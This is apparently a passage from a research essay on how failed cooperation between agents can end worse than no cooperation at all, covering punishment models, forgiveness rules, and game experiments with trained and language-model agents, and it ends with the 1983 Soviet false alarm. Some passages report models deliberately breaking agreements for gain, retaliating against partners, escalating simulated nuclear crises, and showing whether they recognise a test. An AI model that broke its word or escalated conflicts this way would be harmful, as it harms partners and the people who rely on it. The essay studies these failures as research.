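Every pair that tries to cooperate does better than two constant defectors, despite the errors. Agents fall far below the clean failure only when they keep offering cooperation to a partner that never returns it. Forgiver is also less stable than grim trigger, because an agent facing Forgiver earns slightly more with tit-for-tat (178.1) than with Forgiver itself, whereas no other rule does as well against grim trigger as grim trigger itself.

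### Punishments harsher than mutual defection

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment can push it lower for long. Real agents may have other ways to hurt a partner, such as sabotage or an armed attack. Let v be the payoff per round that punishment leaves the offender. A defector gets 5 once and v from then on. If each round counts according to its weight, cooperation is at least as good when

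3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δv,

which means when δ is at least 2/(5 − v). This threshold is 0.5 for v = 1 and about 0.13 for v = −10, so a harsher threat can make much less patient agents cooperate.

The threat does no harm while nobody carries it out, but a false alarm can set it off. Suppose that in each round there is a 2% chance that one agent wrongly detects a defection and starts a permanent fight, in which both get v per round. The average payoff, again with each round weighted, is

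[3(1 − δ) + 0.02δv]/(1 − 0.98δ).

| Payoff during punishment (v) | Cooperation holds if δ is at least | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 | Average payoff at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| −10 | 0.13 | 1.0 | −5.6 |
| −100 | 0.02 | −12.7 | −65.4 |

With the mild punishment, trying to cooperate always yields more than the clean failure's payoff of 1 per round. With the harsh punishment (v = −10), it barely matches that payoff at δ = 0.9 and does far worse at δ = 0.99, because a longer future contains more false alarms and more punishment after them. Agents that patient would have cooperated under the mild threat anyway, so they gain nothing from the harsh one.

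At δ = 0.99, both agents would have been better off never cooperating, but neither can safely stop now. An agent that defects starts the punishment immediately and averages about −9.9, so it keeps cooperating until a false alarm triggers the punishment.

### When a harsh punishment is credible

Without a binding commitment, a punishment that also harms the punisher is credible only if carrying it out would still be in the punisher's interest when the time came. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test because, after a single defection by another tit-for-tat player, the victim would do better to keep cooperating than to start a cycle of retaliation.

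In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu worked out how severe a credible punishment can be. His schemes treat anyone who fails to play their part in a punishment as a new offender, and they can reward those who see it through with a return to cooperation. Even so, a credible punishment can't leave an agent with less, over the whole future, than the agent could secure for itself whatever the others did.

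In a simple scheme of this kind, both agents attack each other for one round after a defection, getting −10 each, and then cooperate again. Suppose an agent could get −8 by sitting out the attack, but both agents would then have to repeat the round. Sitting out would gain the agent 2 now but lose it 13 in the next round, when it would get −10 instead of 3. Both agents therefore go through with the attack if 13δ is at least 2, or δ is at least about 0.15. The same threshold deters the original defection, which has the same gain and loss.

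One round of punishment thus deters almost as well as a permanent fight, which needs a δ of 0.13, and does much less damage after a false alarm. If false alarms occur in 2% of cooperative rounds, the agents average about 2.7 in the long run. They would do worse than in the clean failure only if the single round hurt them so much that v was below −99. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021), which simulates players who can revise their moves until a deadline, also finds that forgiveness matters more in longer interactions, as long as the players can still punish mistakes properly.

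This scheme works only if both agents know that a punishment is under way and when it will end. After a false detection, the accused may see the attack as a new offence and start another round of punishment. The fight could then last much longer than either agent planned.

### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat is a rule that always returns cooperation but also forgives some defections. An agent that defects once gains 2, and if it then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round when its partner punishes it. For patient agents, punishing two defections in three is enough to remove the profit, so the rule can forgive one in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25%, but the formula it quotes yields one third.)

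With 1% errors, two agents using this rule average about 2.97 per round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat. But against a partner that always defects, a generous agent gets only about 0.67, less than the 1 from a clean failure. Generosity also makes sense only when errors are fairly rare. If half of all moves were errors, an agent could infer nothing about its partner's intentions from a move, and constant defection would be the best reply.

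An agent that knows it has defected by mistake can accept its punishment without retaliating. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared this contrite version of tit-for-tat with generous tit-for-tat. Generosity worked very well with partners that had not adapted to noise, while contrition restored cooperation faster with partners that had adapted.

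Murase and Baek describe a rule that combines contrition with protection against exploitation by looking back two rounds. If agents A and B both follow it and A defects by accident, both defect in the next round. A then cooperates while B punishes it, and in the round after that both cooperate. Over the three disturbed rounds, A gets 5, 1 and 0 and B gets 0, 1 and 5, so each ends up with 6 instead of 9. When errors are rare, an agent using this rule does at least as well in the long run as any partner, including one that always defects.

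Contrition is less useful against false detections, because an agent accused of something it did not do has no mistake to make up for. Murase and Baek assume that both agents see every move correctly, but they note that a similar rule for two players can recover from misreadings if misreadings are much rarer than mistaken moves.

Another rule, Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. When both agents move at once, a Pavlov pair recovers from an accidental defection after one round in which both defect. But if they take turns, the same error starts a six-turn cycle of cooperation and defection, as Neill (2001) shows in *Optimality Under Noise*. So whether a remedy works can depend on the timing of moves. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds a related difference for rules that remember only the last round. When moves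 alternate and errors occur, every stable cooperative rule of this kind has to respond at random to mutual defection.

The conditions of competition can also determine how forgiving the winning rules are. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes evolutionary simulations in which more successful rules spread through a population. In Bruce Linster's simulations, whose rules made no errors, grim trigger usually grew to more than half of the population. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund included errors in theirs, and rules close to Pavlov dominated 91.7% of the populations that reached steady cooperation. The simulations also differed in other ways, but grim trigger's weakness under error probably explains much of the difference in results. Developers who train agents in a simulation without mistakes might therefore end up with unforgiving agents that cooperate well only in that simulation.

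### Checking before retaliating

An agent can also try to find out whether a defection was deliberate. In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau propose doing this by looking for anomalies in a player's behaviour. Attention to a partner's past behaviour helped in an earlier tournament in which each move had a 10% chance of being changed by error. Tit-for-tat, which had won two well-known tournaments without such errors, came sixth of 21. Two programs that estimated how strongly their opponents responded to their moves did better, as did a version of tit-for-tat that retaliated only after two defections in a row.

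Checks are most useful when punishment is severe, but they may not be enough. Suppose they catch nine in ten of the false alarms in the permanent-fight example, cutting the chance of an uncaught false alarm from 2% to 0.2% per round. With v = −10 and δ = 0.9, the average payoff rises from 1.0 to 2.8. With δ = 0.99, it rises from −5.6 to about 0.9, which is still slightly worse than the clean failure. A partner might also exploit the checks by defecting rarely enough to pass its defections off as accidents.

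### Partial cooperation

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) argues that agents should be able to fail gracefully. Two agents with different ideas of fairness may never agree on full cooperation, but they can often still cooperate partially. Baumann recommends punishments proportionate to the offence and warns against grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently. He compares this approach to human laws, which often forbid especially harmful acts but don't require people to be as helpful as possible, because such a requirement would be hard to enforce.

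He proposes an agent that maximises

V₁ + αV₂,

where V₁ is its own expected payoff, V₂ is its partner's, and α is the weight it gives the partner. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it values both payoffs equally. At α = 0.2 it would give up 1 point to bring its partner anything more than 5. The agent estimates how much weight its partner gives to it and adopts the same weight, perhaps with a little added as the benefit of the doubt.

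Estimating the other agent's weight is the difficult part. Baumann had not tested the method, and he warns that an agent with a poor understanding of its environment could mistake cooperation for defection. Such mistakes could add up. If two agents each start at α = 1 and keep underestimating the other's weight by a tenth, the weight falls to about 0.35 after ten adjustments and 0.12 after twenty. Adding 0.05 at each adjustment would stop the decline at 0.5.

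Even if α falls to zero, the agents only become selfish and have no wish to hurt each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they then defect and get 1 each, which is the clean failure. The drawback is weaker deterrence, because a partner with δ below 0.5 would have reason to defect even if it expected mutual defection forever after. Mirroring its behaviour would therefore not make it cooperate.

### Agents that read each other's code

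Computer programs may be able to cooperate even without future rounds in which to punish each other. Suppose each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If two developers submit this program, each gets 3. A developer who switches to another program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

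Requiring an exact match makes this arrangement fragile. An extra space or a renamed variable in one program makes both defect, even if the two would always behave the same way. The failure is still clean, and each gets 1. But if the programs attacked any partner whose code did not match, a stray comment could make them attack each other.

More robust programs respond to what the other program would do. But if two programs each simulate the other and copy its move, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever moves. One solution is to look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Two suitably written programs can each find such a proof about the other. Another solution, due to Oesterheld, is to cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 2%, and otherwise to simulate the other program and copy it. The chain of simulations then ends after about 50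 steps on average, and two such programs cooperate however differently their developers have written them. Against a program that always defects, the expected payoff is only slightly lower, at 0.98 instead of 1.

### Punishment as an end in itself

An agent that punishes only to deter defection has no reason to continue once it learns that the alarm was false or that punishment no longer works, but an agent that wants offenders to suffer may continue anyway. In Baumann's formula, such an agent would have a negative α, which his proposal excludes. At α = −0.5, it would give up 1 point to make its partner lose more than 2.

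The Center on Long-Term Risk draws on research into aggression and spite to describe several ways evolution could produce a preference for harm. Punishing others may help an animal get its way, and its descendants may come to value punishment for its own sake. An animal that accepts some loss to harm a rival can also signal that it is willing to accept a large loss to win a dispute. An animal may gain a relative advantage by harming those least closely related to it, and groups whose members harm outsiders may outcompete other groups.

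When success depends on outscoring rivals, an agent can benefit from harming one of them even if both lose points. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. If it has only that rival, its lead grows by 2. With three rivals, the average rival loses 1 point, so the agent gains no ground on the average, and with more than three it loses ground. This kind of spite therefore helps an agent mainly in small groups.

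Some AI training may create similar pressures. The Center on Long-Term Risk is most concerned about training that resembles human evolution, in which agents learn by competing and each agent's progress gives the others a new problem to solve. These pressures probably depend largely on what the training rewards. If developers keep only the agents that outscore their rivals, harming a rival can help an agent survive. If each agent's reward depends only on its own score, harming a rival helps an agent only when it changes how others behave, as successful deterrence does. An agent could learn to punish under either system, but it wouldn't necessarily come to value punishment for its own sake.

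The Center on Long-Term Risk presents no experiment in which training produced spite, and leaves open how an AI system could acquire a preference for harm that would destroy value on a huge scale. It would regard such a preference as a failure of alignment, whereas a false alarm could start a conflict between systems that faithfully serve their developers. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements would also be less effective against a spiteful agent, because it might reject any change that made its threats harmless.

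## Experiments with trained agents and language-model agents

The formal models show how a near miss could be worse than a clean failure, but only experiments can show how often real agents end up in one. Most experiments record only how often agents cooperate. Their results are relevant to near misses only if the game has an outcome worse than what the agents would get without cooperating, and many of the games have no such outcome.

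### Agents trained in separate runs

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied how agents that have learned to cooperate behave with partners they did not learn with. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. They then compared self-play, where each agent meets the partner from its own training run, with cross-play, where it meets an agent from a separate run, much as it might one day meet another company's product.

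One of the training methods, LOLA, makes each agent account for how its choices will change what its partner learns. Agents trained this way cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in self-play and cross-play. That game has only one obvious way to cooperate, so separate runs found the same one.

Bach or Stravinsky has two. The players want to go to the same concert but have different favourites. The payoffs in each round were as follows, with A's first:

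| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach gives the higher total payoff, while meeting at Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. In self-play, pairs of agents trained with LOLA settled on different concerts in different runs. When an agent from a Bach pair met one from a Stravinsky pair, each went to the concert it had learned to choose, and both got 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this result unsurprising, but argues that researchers should judge training methods by their scores in such cross-play as well as in self-play.

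Getting 0 every round is slightly worse than a clean failure, because a player that knows nothing about its partner can still choose at random. If A picks Bach one time in three, it averages 4/3 whatever B does, and B can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by picking Bach two times in three. Two strangers who randomized this way would do better than two well-trained agents from incompatible runs.

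Punishment can make such a clash permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in repeated games of this kind, two agents can each follow a fair rule and still punish each other as harshly as the game allows. In Bach or Stravinsky, the harshest punishment is to insist on one's own favourite, so both agents do that and get nothing from then on.

### Fairness mistaken for defection

The team's other bargaining game shows how an agent can misread a partner with a different idea of fairness. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward. Under a rule that also rewards equality, the agent that gains less can sometimes take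 a disagreement coin.

For this game the team also used a version of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. Some of these agents classified their partner's moves as defection and punished them, even though the partner was following an impartial rule of its own. In the original method, the punishing agent played selfishly, which is the clean failure. Stastny and colleagues replaced this with a policy that minimises the partner's reward. In the coin game, an agent can do this by waiting and leaving even its own coin on the grid, so nobody collects anything.

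The table gives cross-play scores, where 0 stands for complete mutual punishment and 1 for the best result under either rule.

| First agent's rule | Second agent wants the highest total | Second agent wants equality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two rules clashed badly in one arrangement (0.12) and hardly at all in the other (0.92). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also clashed much more in one arrangement than in the other.

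A score of 0.12 may well be worse than a clean failure, because two selfish agents would at least have picked up their own coins. The size of the gap is unknown because the team compared the agents with complete punishment, not selfish play.

The agents first judged a partner's move by simulating long stretches of later play, but these estimates were so noisy that the agents detected defections that hadn't happened. The team switched to comparing the immediate rewards.

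The last row and column of the table show the remedy, a flexible agent that accepts either rule. This agent first checks whether its partner is following a different rule. If so, it picks again at random from the rules it accepts, and it punishes only behavior that neither rule explains. Making the first agent flexible raises the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making the second flexible raises it to 0.69. Agents that accept several rules still fail if they share none.

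A flexible agent, which accepts either rule, ends up following its partner's preferred rule if the partner accepts no other. Developers therefore have a reason to make their own agents stubborn and hope that others will be flexible, which recreates the race to commit.

Other researchers have tested agents with unfamiliar partners. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) reviews some of this work, including Melting Pot, a set of dozens of scenarios that pair trained agents with partners they have never encountered. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which the players share a reward, agents that scored well with copies of themselves did worse with a model of a human player and, to a lesser extent, with real people.

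Their own experiments also give teammates a shared reward, but vary the task instead of the partner. Agents must reach exits on a grid crossed by coloured lasers, and an agent can block a laser of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. On new layouts that agents could solve without helping each other, 81% of agents reached an exit after training on 500 layouts, and whole teams succeeded up to 79% of the time. On layouts that required help, 29% of agents still reached an exit, but whole teams succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Partial success was a poor sign of cooperation. It did no harm here, though, because the agents kept the reward for every exit they reached and had no reason to punish each other.

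### Four ways to support cooperation

Researchers have used language models to test several mechanisms that are supposed to make cooperation safe. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models four games in which each player gains by letting the others down: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players name a price and the lower bidder gets a bonus at the other's expense. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model played every other, and the team collected more than 50,000 decisions. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

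The first mechanism was repetition. After each round, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners each round and saw their new partner's record. One version also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a third party decide for them, following a plan everyone knew in advance. Under contracts, they agreed on payments that depended on what each player did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

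The table shows average scores, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models | GPT-4o | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.34 | not tested |
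| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | 0.26 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but its average score was below zero, so it would have done better to defect. Its partners gained from its mistakes. In the team's Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an exploited player gets 0 and its partner gets 3, so together they get more than two defectors, who get 1 each.

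With a mechanism in place, no model averaged less than zero. This is some evidence against a general fear of near misses, since contracts and mediators raised payoffs even among models that handled them imperfectly. But these games could hardly have produced a near miss worse than a clean failure for the group as a whole, because universal defection already gives the lowest possible total in all four. The mechanisms only moved points between players or changed when they cooperated, and no player could attack another or destroy the common fund. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested whether mechanisms help agents escape a clean failure, but did not include the kind of punishment that could leave them worse off than one.

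The results on reputation are less reassuring. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The longer chain of records made cooperation rarer, even though it should help players tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions, because the other players have to judge correctly who was at fault in each dispute.

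Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.56, apparently because it was sometimes too generous to models that occasionally defected. Selection mostly removed this problem by making the models that defected rarer.

### Agreements that lead to crashes

The clearest near miss in these experiments comes from Chicken, which has an outcome worse than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a newer version of the benchmark, which has 1,535 high-stakes stories. In one, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. In the main tests, each model played both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total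 payoff 61% of the time overall, 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 77% in Chicken.

The team then described five aids to cooperation in the prompts of six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Side payments also helped, as did penalties for breaking a contract. Contracts without penalties raised the share by only 3 points.

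In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% when the prompt described messages between the players and to 38% when it described a contract. When the models were told that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight. Both sides reasoned the same way, so each broke the agreement expecting the other to keep it.

The earlier Chicken table gives an idea of what this could cost. In that table, every outcome except a crash gives the two drivers a total of 6, so their joint payoff depends only on how often they crash. If a crash gives each driver K and happens with probability c, the joint average is

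6(1 − c) + 2Kc.

Each driver can also secure 1 by swerving, which gives the pair a guaranteed total of 2.

| Prompt | Crash rate | Joint average at K = 0 | Joint average at K = −10 | Average falls below 2 when K is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6% | 5.6 | 4.4 | −30 |
| Messages | 26% | 4.4 | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| Contract | 38% | 3.7 | −3.9 | −2.3 |

These payoffs are illustrative, because the stories in the benchmark have their own payoffs, between −10 and 10. But unlike most others, this comparison covers the same situation with and without an agreement and includes an outcome bad enough to matter. It found that an agreement the models only partly trusted was worse than no agreement.

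The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of near misses. First, the agreement was a paragraph in a prompt. The models did not negotiate it, and nothing enforced it. An enforced contract that fixed both drivers' actions would have prevented the crashes. Second, each model played against itself, which makes it more likely that both sides will break the agreement for the same reason. A model that drives on might avoid a crash if its partner keeps the agreement.

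### Broken contracts and retaliation

Agents that bargain for themselves also break agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), customer and supplier agents make contracts in ordinary language and then decide whether to honour them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more than a cooperative reference agent by defecting on a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. The agents were no more reliable when compliance was likely to succeed, so difficult terms do not explain the defections.

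A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' defections as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers' defections. When a partner defected, agents defected in return in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. If agents retaliate at that rate whether or not a breach was deliberate, about two in five supplier breaches would bring retaliation even though the supplier had not clearly intended them. This combination of accidental breaches and reliable punishment makes tit-for-tat fragile. The rates of defection and retaliation do not show whether any pair ended up poorer than it would have been with no contract.

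Retaliation doesn't necessarily spread. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters imposed a betrayal on an agent and observed its response. The paper's formula corresponds to a market in which two producers with outputs x and y earn x(15 − x − y) and y(15 − x − y). Each earns about 28.1 if both limit output to 3.75, compared with 25 if they never cooperate and both produce 5.

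In round 6 the experimenters raised the partner's output to 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5. At those outputs the agent earns about 21.9 and its partner 24.6, so both do worse than in the clean failure. In round 7 the experimenters cut the partner's output to 2.5 as an apology, and the agent went back to 3.75. The damage was small and brief. But because the apology was scripted, the test shows only that the agent could forgive, not that two agents would have returned to cooperation on their own. Buyers might also have preferred the retaliation, since cooperation here means producing less.

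*When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4, an older model, defected permanently after the other player defected once. This strategy, called grim trigger, leads to nothing worse than a clean failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Two companion studies examine whether agents break promises for their own benefit or indiscriminately. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) has agents announce an action publicly and then choose privately. *When Agents Lie* extends this to repeated games with mixed groups of models, and notes that earlier work treated all broken promises alike, whoever gained from them. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because penalties can deter an agent that profits from breaking its word, whereas an agent that harms even itself, like the one that ordered all ten units of wood, needs a better memory or a chance to check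 its order.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Some outcomes in crisis simulations are far worse than any clean failure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever withdrew or accommodated its opponent, even under severe pressure.

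Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. This alone does not show that the threats were irrational, because in the earlier worked example a threat is worth making if the target gives in more than a third of the time. Conflict also accelerated when both sides were highly credible. Credibility is supposed to make deterrence and agreements work, but when both leaders are committed to carrying out their threats, it can also leave neither able to back down.

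The simulation's outcomes are weaker evidence about failed cooperation than they might seem, because the leaders start as opponents in a crisis. An attack may result from that conflict rather than from an agreement that almost worked. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same crisis with no agreement, with one that both sides keep, and with one that seems to break at the last moment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers both arms control and escalation, so it would suit this comparison.

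### Whether better models fail less, or fail worse

More capable models do not consistently reach better outcomes. The table shows how often some of the models that Cobben and colleagues tested reached the highest total payoff when they played against themselves.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 76% |
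| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 35% |

A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters did better overall than GPT-5.2. Capability seems to help more when a mechanism rewards those who understand it. In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to hand their decision to a mediator even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

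More cooperative models reach good outcomes more often with copies of themselves, but they can lose more when they play other models (cross-play). Cobben and colleagues found that results were 6 points worse on average in cross-play, and that the most cooperative models took most of the loss. GPT-4o's negative score has the same cause. An agent that cooperates only with those who cooperate in return would avoid much of this loss, but it would need to judge its partners correctly.

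There is little evidence on whether more capable agents do more damage when they fail to cooperate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are far more capable than GPT-4o, and their breaches of contract were often deliberate, but the games differ too much to compare the harm. Nobody seems to have made the same agreement fail for a weak and a strong model and measured how far each model's payoffs fell. The stone-and-wood game could not settle the question, because payoffs in it cannot fall below zero.

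### What game experiments leave out

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that more experiments of this kind will reveal how advanced agents will behave. In simple games, she argues, it is easy to tell who cooperated but hard to know whether the result carries over to real life. In complex settings, it is hard to separate agents' willingness to cooperate from their general reasoning ability. These objections apply to the good results as well as the bad ones.

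The two large benchmarks illustrate her concern about framing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the plain games of Tewolde and colleagues, but two copies of it cooperated in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories of Cobben and colleagues. The first team told the models to maximise their own points, while the second described realistic dangers. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their stories, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. A low failure rate in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

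GPT-4o tends to choose at random, so its cooperation in the plain games may partly be the weak strategy that Tilli warns about. That cooperation may disappear if a later version plays better. Conversely, an agent that ruins a deal because it forgets something may be mistaken for a hostile one.

Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of the tested models for signs that they recognised the test. The average rate was 0.34%, and no model was above 2%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check detects only suspicions that a model writes down.

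### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli instead proposes studying the properties of agents separately. Researchers would first determine how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and then measure how strongly particular agents have it. Because they would test one property at a time, they could use many different tasks, control for reasoning ability and wording, and disguise the test more easily.

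In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language models shared a common resource. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, they managed it more sustainably when they considered universalisation, or what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

Her list, which draws on a 2025 workshop, has five clusters of properties. Each cluster contains at least one property that seems directly relevant to near misses.

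| Cluster | Property | Why it could matter when cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Positional preferences | A spiteful agent may prolong a punishment that no longer deters anyone |
| Modelling itself and others | Baseline assumptions about strangers | An agent that expects bad faith is more likely to take an accident for a betrayal |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | A careful agent avoids promises that it may be unable to keep |
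| Norms | Normative competence | An agent that recognises another fairness rule need not punish it |
| Strategy | Exploitability | An agent that forgives everything invites partners to take advantage |

The last column applies the list and is not part of it. Tilli does not claim that any property is good or bad in itself, because its effect depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. Credibility, for instance, makes both promises and threats more effective. She also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. Today's models may rarely deceive because developers have trained them to be helpful and harmless, so their behavior is weak evidence of how agents trained for other purposes would behave.

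The approach could fail if researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one. Tilli therefore keeps simulated games to check predictions. If measurements suggest that two agents will misread each other's fairness rules, researchers can run a game to see whether they do.

### A direct test of the near-miss claim

A direct test would keep the situation the same and vary only how the attempt at cooperation ends. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of agents to five conditions.

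| Condition | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | The agents act alone | Payoff of a clean failure (N) |
| Kept agreement | The agents negotiate and a program carries out the deal | Payoff of cooperation (C) |
| Broken agreement | The experimenters change one agent's final action | Payoff of a near miss after a real breach (M) |
| False report | Both agents keep the deal, but one hears that the other broke it | Payoff of a near miss after a misreading (M) |
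| No interference | The agents negotiate and act freely | Chance of success (p) and share of failures that are near misses (q) |

Play would have to continue for many rounds after the breach, because much of the harm in the models comes from retaliation. The agents should also come from different developers, because copies of one agent share habits and fairness rules.

Each condition needs two versions. In the first, an agent that feels cheated can only stop cooperating. In the second, it can also give up some of its own payoff to damage its partner. If the models of punishment are right, broken agreements and false reports should lead to payoffs well below N mainly in the second version. If payoffs stay near N even there, agents contain disputes better than the models imply. Researchers could then gradually increase the damage to see whether agents become more careful, as informed drivers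 do in Chicken.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) already provides part of the method. It sets the result of a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so experimenters can study a betrayal without waiting for one to occur. Each agent then decides whether to apologise, gives its reasons and chooses its next move. But each scenario is a separate trial and both agents are copies of the same model, so the design captures only the first response to a betrayal, not the feud that might follow.

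Experiments also need enough runs to detect rare near misses. In the earlier break-even table, a near-miss payoff of −100 made an attempt worthwhile only if near misses occurred less than about 2% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, researchers would need about 150 independent runs of the same pairing without a near miss. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models, game and mechanism three times, which is enough to compare averages across thousands of decisions but would almost always miss a rare disaster between two particular agents.

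## Incidents in crises, markets and AI systems

Real incidents have stakes that experiments can't reproduce, though nobody controls the conditions. Four cases bear on near misses: a false missile alarm, a stock-market crash, petrol prices in Germany and an attack by AI agents on a company. For each, the questions are what linked the parties, what went slightly wrong, and whether the result was worse than if they had had no link.

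### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and US-Soviet relations were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

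Petrov later said he was far from certain. He thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he didn't trust the new system. The ground radars had detected nothing, although it was too early for them to detect much.

The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once a century, so about 1% of alarms are real. Suppose also that only one real attack in 50 would start with as few as five missiles, while false alarms always show that few. The chance that this alarm is real then falls to about one in 5,000.

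The two countries deterred each other by threatening to answer an attack with a devastating one of their own. The models of punishment set off by error have the same arrangement, but the punishment here would have been far worse than any in those tables. The error was a false detection that did no damage, so the incident was a close call and cannot itself count as worse than a clean failure.

What the clean failure would have been is also hard to say. Without nuclear deterrence there would have been no retaliation to trigger by mistake, but the two sides might have fought a large conventional war. Someone who thinks deterrence prevented such a war will judge the risk of false alarms differently from someone who thinks the war was never likely.

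The common claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. He had no authority to launch anything. His report went to more senior officers, and a decision to retaliate would have involved the country's leaders, any of whom might have doubted the alarm. But these safeguards were not independent. Three independent checks that each miss one false alarm in ten will all miss the same one only once in a thousand, but if the second and third rely on the first one's result, the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten.

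Other false alarms also ended without a launch. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a simulated attack from a training exercise, in 1980 a faulty chip produced another false attack warning, and in 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. This record is only limited evidence that the risk was low. Even if each of the four alarms had had an even chance of leading to a launch, there would have been a one in 16 chance that none did.

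### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

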